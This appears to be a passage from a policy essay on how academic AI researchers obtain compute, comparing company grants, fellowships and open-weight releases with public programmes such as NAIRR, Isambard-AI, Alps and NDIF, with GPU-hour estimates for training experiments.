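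| Amazon Build on Trainium | Models that run on Trainium | Yes, in open-weight models and their own |
| OpenAI researcher credits | OpenAI's public models | No |
| Anthropic researcher credits | Anthropic's standard models | No |
| Anthropic fellowship | Mainly open models and public services | Yes, in open models |

Anthropic's fellows work with people who have access to the company's own models, but Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use "external infrastructure", meaning open models and services that anyone can pay for. The fellowship provides advice and money for compute, and most of its projects will probably use models that an unsponsored academic could also download or rent.

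The money still lets fellows study much larger models. At $2.74 an hour each, $15,000 a month rents seven or eight H100s continuously, while the typical academic has four GPUs for a few days. Holding Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Lederman and Mahowald used to study self-reports, takes 11 GPUs, which would cost about $30 an hour. A fellow could run it for about 20 days a month, or the much larger Kimi K3 for about three.

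NVIDIA's limit of eight GPUs restricts model size more. Eight GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for 320 billion parameters at two bytes each, with no room for activations. That is enough for Qwen3-235B, but not for Llama 3.1 405B unless the researcher stores its parameters at lower precision.

The NVIDIA grant is more useful for training. Judging by Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, one run of Pythia-6.9B takes about 6,700 H100-hours, so 30,000 hours would be enough for four runs. A group could train the pair of 7-billion-parameter models needed to test whether attention design explains Venkatesh's results, then train both again with a different random seed. On four A100s, the first pair alone would take 11 months.

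The 20-run experiment on training data would need about 15,000 H100-hours with Pythia-1B, or half the grant. With Pythia-2.8B it would need about 60,000, or twice the grant. A grant of this size therefore raises the limit for a well-designed training experiment to between one and three billion parameters, still far below the size of frontier models.

NVIDIA's rule on models could affect interpretability research more than its limits on size do. A researcher comparing how two open-weight models store facts might choose Gemma and Llama because Google and the Fudan group have already published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for them. To follow the rule, she would have to add a Nemotron model or use one in place of Gemma or Llama, and she might have to train its SAEs herself. She could do that, since training one SAE can take as little as 12 H100-hours. She would still study the same question, but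 in a different model.

Company grants probably change research most through conditions on which models to use. An academic can easily add a model to an experiment, but changing her subject could mean giving up years of expertise, so a condition on models is more likely than a condition on topics to change what grant holders do. The effect may be small, because the phrase "wherever possible" allows exceptions. It is easy to measure by counting how often grant holders used Nemotron models before and after their awards.

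Nobody appears to have made that count, or a similar one for fellowship papers. For fellows, it would help to know the size of each model studied, whether it was open or closed, and which models the same people had studied before. If most fellows used open models with under 10 billion parameters despite having the money for much larger ones, four-month deadlines or existing tools would explain the choice better than a lack of compute.

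### Free models

Companies reach the most academics by publishing a model's weights, which researchers can use without an application. The weights give every researcher the result of a training run they could not afford, and a reason to study that model instead of another.

Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers that studied or used Google's BERT or one of two close relatives. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. These include papers by company researchers, and some used BERT only for comparison. The count shows how quickly a free model can spread, but not what its users would have studied without it.

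Companies gain from this too, because outsiders find faults and improve the model without pay, and new staff arrive already familiar with the company's tools. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a widely used model can set standards, such as how models represent text, before competitors can establish theirs.

Releasing a model can also promote research that the company wants. When Meta researchers released the OPT language models in 2022, they wrote that the release could help outsiders work with them on robustness and on problems such as bias and toxic language. Academics were free to choose other problems, but the release made these cheaper to study, which may have attracted people to them.

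Releasing a model for free affects which models researchers study much more than which questions they ask. Researchers can use open weights to study grammar, jailbreaks or memory for facts, and the company usually doesn't choose the topic. But they all depend on which models, sizes and checkpoints the company releases. The test proposed earlier, which compares papers on Gemma 2 before and after Gemma Scope with papers on similar models, would show how strongly free releases affect the choice of model.

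### How much research companies pay for

Hao and colleagues counted the funders of foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024. Of the papers whose type of funder they could identify, 848 (85.5%) named a government, 291 (29.3%) a company and 102 (10.3%) a foundation.

The reported number of such papers is 998, but the percentages fit a total of about 992. The three shares add up to more than 100% because many papers have several funders. Even if every paper without government money had a company funder, at least 147 of the 291 company-funded papers would also have had government support. So for at least half of these papers, company money supplemented public funding rather than replacing it.

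The 29.3% share with company money covers only the 15.3% of papers that name a funder. The share across all papers could be as low as about 4.5%, if none of the others had company money, or well above 29.3%. Papers that name no funder may come from company staff, who have no grant to acknowledge, or from academics who left the acknowledgement out. A language model extracted the funding information, and it may have missed some funders, since it missed many of the GPU counts in the same papers.

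The figure also doesn't measure the size or terms of the support. A $1,000 credit and a $3 million grant would both count once. Hao and colleagues don't compare the topics or models of company-funded papers with those of other papers, so their data show that company money is common but give no evidence of selection, direction or silence. The data could be used for a first test, since each record includes the paper's subject and the type of model it used. If company-funded papers used the funder's own models more often than other papers on the same subject did, selection and direction would both be possible explanations.

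### Joint papers

Academics can also get a company's compute by writing papers with its staff. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares purely academic, purely industrial and mixed teams. It uses a sample of 9,253 papers from Papers with Code, a database that linked papers to their software. The sample covers four fields, including language processing (3,272 papers) and computer vision (2,308 papers).

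Purely academic teams still wrote most of the literature, and their practices differed clearly from those of teams with industry authors. Mixed teams chose research questions more like those of companies, and their papers and code were more successful. Houssard concludes that if academic and industrial research are becoming more alike, it is through these teams.

The result fits a direction effect, in which academics who work with a company adopt its interests. It fits selection equally well, because academics whose interests already match a company's are the most likely to join its projects. Following the same academics before, during and after a joint project would help separate these explanations. If their purely academic papers stayed on their earlier subjects, the company's influence would seem to end with the project.

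The sample also includes only papers linked to code, so it probably misses theoretical work and studies that release no software, which are more often academic. The mixed teams may therefore be closer to typical academics than the comparison suggests.

Houssard also summarizes earlier studies, which he says suggest that AI research has been narrowing, with industry-authored papers increasingly concentrated on a limited set of tasks and methods. That could reduce the variety of models too, but a field can also narrow because one method works better than the rest, as happened when transformers replaced older designs. To show that company ties cause the narrowing, a study would have to find that academics narrowed their work more after gaining those ties than similar academics without them.

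### What companies might keep out of print

The published terms of these programmes mostly encourage publication. Google expects it, Amazon and Anthropic describe papers as the normal outcome, and NVIDIA invites research into the weaknesses and "failure modes" of its own Nemotron models. If company support leaves some results unpublished, that is probably less because of written bans than because recipients want to keep the support.

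Studies of misuse carry the clearest risk. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which dates from the time of GPT-3, welcomes research on the company's models but says OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions" over publications on security or misuse. It also asks researchers to report security flaws to the company at once. This is normal practice in computer security, where companies get time to fix a flaw before researchers publish it. But "appropriate actions" is vague and could cover anything from fixing the flaw to restricting an account.

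A researcher studying a closed model would have to stop if the company banned their account. OpenAI has published advice for academics who think it banned them because of their research. They can appeal, but they must follow the same usage rules as other customers. Researchers who test how to get harmful answers from a model therefore have a reason to choose milder tests or an open-weight model. Michaelov and colleagues would recommend an open-weight model anyway, but testing one doesn't show how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

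The hope of a job or another grant could also make researchers reluctant to publish results that reflect badly on the company. Anthropic fellows know that many earlier fellows received job offers, and NVIDIA limits each person to one award a year and makes a new decision each time. No study cited here has found this happening. More than 80% of fellows produced papers, but that can't settle the question because the figure doesn't show whether the remaining projects failed, ran out of time or stayed private.

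Former OpenAI staff have said they were cautious about which projects to start. Academics with company grants are in a stronger position, because a university employs them and the company cannot forbid them to publish work on open models. Their position is weakest when their evidence comes from the company, as with an experiment on a closed model.

### The case for accepting company support

Without company grants, most of the research they support would be smaller or would not happen, rather than become independent. A group with four A100s would need about 22 months to train both pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, far longer than a typical project lasts. A grant that pays for this training therefore widens what academics can realistically study, even if it is tied to a Nemotron model.

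Sponsored academics also act more independently than concerns about company influence suggest. Houssard cites research on other fields in which academics used a company's resources for their own purposes, reused data from joint projects in purely academic work, and took out patents to stop companies from exploiting their results. He doubts that this fully applies to AI, where universities depend more on companies than in most fields. But Kantamneni and colleagues, including coauthors from Google DeepMind, used sparse autoencoders released by Google to produce some of the best-known evidence against the method.

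Several programmes also let researchers choose any topic, and their publication conditions favour openness. An academic who wants free choice of model can apply for TPUs, and one who accepts NVIDIA's rule can still publish any findings. These programmes distort research much less than a contract that let the sponsor veto results would.

Companies can change or end their academic grants, credits and fellowships. By August 2026, NVIDIA had stopped accepting applications, according to NVIDIA's *Academic Grant Program*, although Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* still gave a registration deadline of 1 October. A PhD takes several years, while NVIDIA's GPU-hours last six months, OpenAI's credits one year and Anthropic's fellowships four months. A student can use any of them for one experiment but can't safely plan a thesis around them, which favours short projects that can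 start at once.

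## Public compute and fully open models

Companies can withdraw their support for academics or tie it to a product, so public money is the main alternative. Governments can give researchers time on public supercomputers to train their own models. They can also pay for fully open models and shared services, so that academics can study models they could not train themselves.

### The US National AI Research Resource

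The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States computing time, datasets and credits for commercial AI services. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*), but NSF is making it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center. The money pays for a web portal, user support, training and coordination. The same money could have rented about 290 H100 GPUs for the five years at October 2026 prices.

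The NAIRR pilot's computing time comes mostly from machines that NSF had already funded for science in general. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five systems with about 1,360 H100s or similar chips between them, plus several with older GPUs. CSET estimated in 2024 that the first set of machines was as fast as about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that speed came from the Summit supercomputer, which was due to close that October. The pilot had allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total on these machines, less than twice what Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B.

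NAIRR also depends partly on more than 25 private partners, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By January 2026, the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the programme to hide their proposals from the private partners.

### Britain and Switzerland

Britain's AI Research Resource offers time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with GPUs closely related to the H100. Its smallest awards give up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months and are open to academics in any field, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the country's main public research funder. Another call offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours per project over six months.

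The largest awards range from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The call for these awards, which closed in July 2026, was for uses of AI in science, such as nuclear fusion and medical research. A study of how language models store facts would not have fit that call well. NAIRR, by contrast, lists interpretability among its priorities.

Switzerland has concentrated its public compute in one machine, Alps. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the national AI initiative would soon provide 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. In 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre used Alps to train Apertus, a fully open language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

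### What an award can train

Nobody appears to have published the average size of a NAIRR award, and the programme set no upper limit on requests in 2024, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The best available guide is a sample request that Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present as excellent in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. It asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, with estimates based on the A100, and 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips.

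The table shows how many complete training runs each award covers. The last column gives the largest Pythia model for which the award covers the 20-run experiment described earlier (four data mixes with five random seeds each).

| Source of compute | GPU-hours | Pythia-1B runs | Pythia-2.8B runs | Pythia-6.9B runs | Largest model for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a 123-day project | 11,800 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 160 million |
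| UK, smallest award | 10,000 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 160 million |
| NAIRR sample request, GPUs only | 50,000 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 1 billion |
| UK, medium award, maximum | 150,000 | 195 | 50 | 22 | 6.9 billion |
| UK, largest award, maximum | 1,400,000 | 1,822 | 470 | 211 | Above 6.9 billion |

*Calculated from Khandelwal and colleagues' tuned times on four GPUs, using A100 times for the first and third rows and H100 times for the others.*

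The smallest UK award, 10,000 GPU-hours, does little to increase the size of model researchers can train. Spread over three months, it keeps fewer than five GPUs busy, about as many as a typical academic already has, though the award's GPUs are faster. The NAIRR request would raise the limit for a well-designed training experiment from 160 million parameters to 1 billion, and the largest award in the UK's medium range would raise it to 6.9 billion.

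These figures are optimistic for newer training recipes. OLMo-1B was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B, so the smallest UK award would cover one OLMo-1B run, compared with 13 Pythia-1B runs.

Compute awards support more research when the models studied are already trained. Making Gemma Scope took about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 36,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at half their listed speed. An award of 50,000 H100-hours would therefore be enough to train a full set of sparse autoencoders for a 9-billion-parameter model, if the group could store 22.5 petabytes of activations.

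### What users do with the time

No programme described here appears to publish how large its users' models are, or which existing models they study. NAIRR comes closest, since it lists each award's lead researcher, title, abstract and resources, and requires a final report. Someone could use the list to find the resulting papers and record the models in them.

The available examples of projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot are mostly applications of AI to other sciences. The first 35 projects ranged from the safety of language models to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NVIDIA, which gave pilot users at least four of its DGX machines for a month, describes projects on fluid simulation, battery materials and disease outbreaks. The company has an interest in publicizing practical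 successes, so its examples are a poor guide to the other projects.

A few cases suggest that compute awards lead researchers to use larger models. A Stanford student working on robots told Stanford HAI that his project needed models with at least 7 billion parameters and would have been impossible without NSF's GPU-hours, though applicants to such programmes have a strong incentive to say this.

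The Hubble models are a better example for research on how models work. To study memorisation, a group led from the University of Southern California trained them with help from the pilot. The group trained models in pairs, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, and inserted passages such as invented biographies into the training data of only one model in each pair, so that it could attribute a memorised passage to its insertion. They found that a model is more likely to memorise a passage that makes up a larger share of the training text. Judging by the Pythia timings, training one 8-billion-parameter pair on 500 billion tokens would take four A100s nearly two years.

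NAIRR names only successful applicants, so NSF would have to share its rejected applications for anyone to run the test proposed earlier, which compares successful applicants with those who were narrowly rejected.

### What fully open models add

A fully open model gives every researcher the records of a training run as well as the final model. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a set of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data. It also published the checkpoints, the training code, and tools for reconstructing exactly which text a model had been trained on by any step.

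OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, extends this to larger and more modern models of up to 32 billion parameters. It includes checkpoints from the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, which researchers used to trace the ability to report injected thoughts to preference optimisation.

Suppose a model correctly answers a hard exam question. With only the weights, a researcher can find the activations that produce the answer, but cannot tell whether the model worked it out or the exam was in its training data. If she also has the training data, she can search it for the question. If she finds it, she can use the checkpoints to see whether the model learned the answer soon after training on the question.

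With a model's data, code and checkpoints, researchers can also run some training experiments without repeating the whole run. The Pythia team repeated the last 7% of training from a late checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on their tests. For Pythia-6.9B, repeating 7% of training takes about 12 days on four A100s, compared with 170 days for the whole run. This method can test only changes made late in training, so it cannot show what would have happened if the model had seen different text from the start.

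Open training data can also disappear. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, contained a large collection of copyrighted books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group. Apertus's developers tried to avoid this problem by respecting website owners' requests not to use their text.

### Reading large models on shared machines

Fully open models are much smaller than the largest open-weight models, which most research groups don't have enough memory to load. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded shared service led by Northeastern University, lets researchers study these larger models remotely.

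Suppose a researcher wants to know where Llama 3.1 405B stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On her laptop, she uses NDIF's software library, nnsight, to write a short program that runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves the activations for the word "Tower" after layer 60, and then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum with those activations copied in. The library turns the program into a list of operations, each attached to a point in the model. The server runs them as the text passes through the layers and returns only what she asked for, such as the probability of "Paris" in the second run.

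Many researchers can share one copy of the model because each program changes only the activations for its own text, not the parameters. If 50 groups each kept their own copy, they would need at least 550 A100s, most of which would be idle while people wrote code or read results.

Running the program on the server also avoids a lot of data transfer, since the activations from every layer of this model take about 4 terabytes per million tokens. NDIF therefore suits targeted experiments better than training sparse autoencoders, which needs activations from billions of tokens.

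Researchers cannot pre-train models on NDIF, and its operators decide how long to host each model. If they stop hosting one, anyone with enough GPUs can still download it and repeat experiments that used it.

### Many small awards or a few large projects

A government with 2 million H100-hours to give out, the total for UKRI's medium-sized call, could let 130 groups each run the 20-run experiment at 1 billion parameters, 33 groups at 2.8 billion, or 15 groups at 6.9 billion.

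Small awards spread the money among more ideas and universities, and one badly planned experiment wastes little of it. But a group with four A100s can already train Pythia-1B in 18 days, so a small award mostly saves it time. Larger awards let groups run proper experiments at model sizes where they otherwise couldn't.

Groups that already have good hardware are often the best placed to win large awards. Michael and Middelkoop report that NAIRR proposals commonly fail because they don't show that the team has worked at a similar scale. Requiring this evidence is a sensible precaution against wasted time, but it disadvantages groups that have never had the GPUs to gain that experience. NAIRR's start-up awards help by offering up to three months on one machine after a review of about two weeks. A group can use this time to run small tests and then base a larger request on the results.

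A large project that publishes everything avoids much of this trade-off. Based on the same timings, training the main Pythia models today would take roughly 25,000 H100-hours, or 50,000 for both versions of the family (trained with and without duplicate text). The 50,000 hours are 2.5% of the 2-million-hour budget, and academics still use the models three years later. In 2025, NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science, about half of it from NSF.

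If everyone studies the same model, researchers may mistake its quirks for general facts. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for several model families that deliberately differ in one respect, such as attention design or training data. These families would also let researchers answer questions that they can't answer with existing models, including the one Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen left open.

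### More hardware or more access

Recent American spending has gone mainly towards access to computing. NSF's $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs pays for coordination, training and curriculum development, while states, universities, companies and charities pool the computing resources (NSF).

Before the pilot, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems. A group with no experience of supercomputers gains little from hours it cannot use, and Allen and Taufer ask whether researchers at poorer institutions even know how to apply. They also point out that the award that funds ACCESS, the older NSF programme that allocates time on many of the same machines, ends in 2027.

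But support staff do not add GPU-hours. If NAIRR had all 1,360 of its newer GPUs to itself all year, it could give about 240 projects 50,000 GPU-hours each. Other scientists also use these machines, so the real number is lower. NAIRR does not appear to publish the share of good proposals it cuts back or rejects for lack of hours, which would be the most useful figure for choosing between hardware and access.

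### Whether public money should chase the frontier

The main argument for public frontier models is independence from companies. If only companies can train the most capable systems, governments and academics have to rely on them for evidence about how training produces dangerous behaviour. Large public training runs also give people outside companies the engineering skill to judge the companies' claims.

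The Pythia timings, scaled up, imply that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on its 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.4 million H100-hours, more than twice the largest UK award. Apertus was still well behind the best models of 2025. A public programme that tried to keep up would have to spend far more every year, and each model would lose most of its value when the next one appeared.

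Academics can already inspect open-weight models that are close to the frontier, so a public model that copied them would add little. Companies rarely provide the training data, the checkpoints, or a second model that differs in exactly one way. Producing these also takes much less compute at 7 or 30 billion parameters than at a trillion. One run at OLMo's largest size, on about 6 trillion tokens, would take roughly 600,000 H100-hours, so a single award from the top of the UK range could cover two models that differ in only one way.

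If some dangerous behaviour arises only when a model with hundreds of billions of parameters trains on a particular kind of data, a matched pair of 32-billion-parameter models would not show it. Several countries could pool their machines for an occasional experiment at the larger size, but a government that wants regular evidence about frontier training would probably get it sooner by requiring companies to give outside researchers access.
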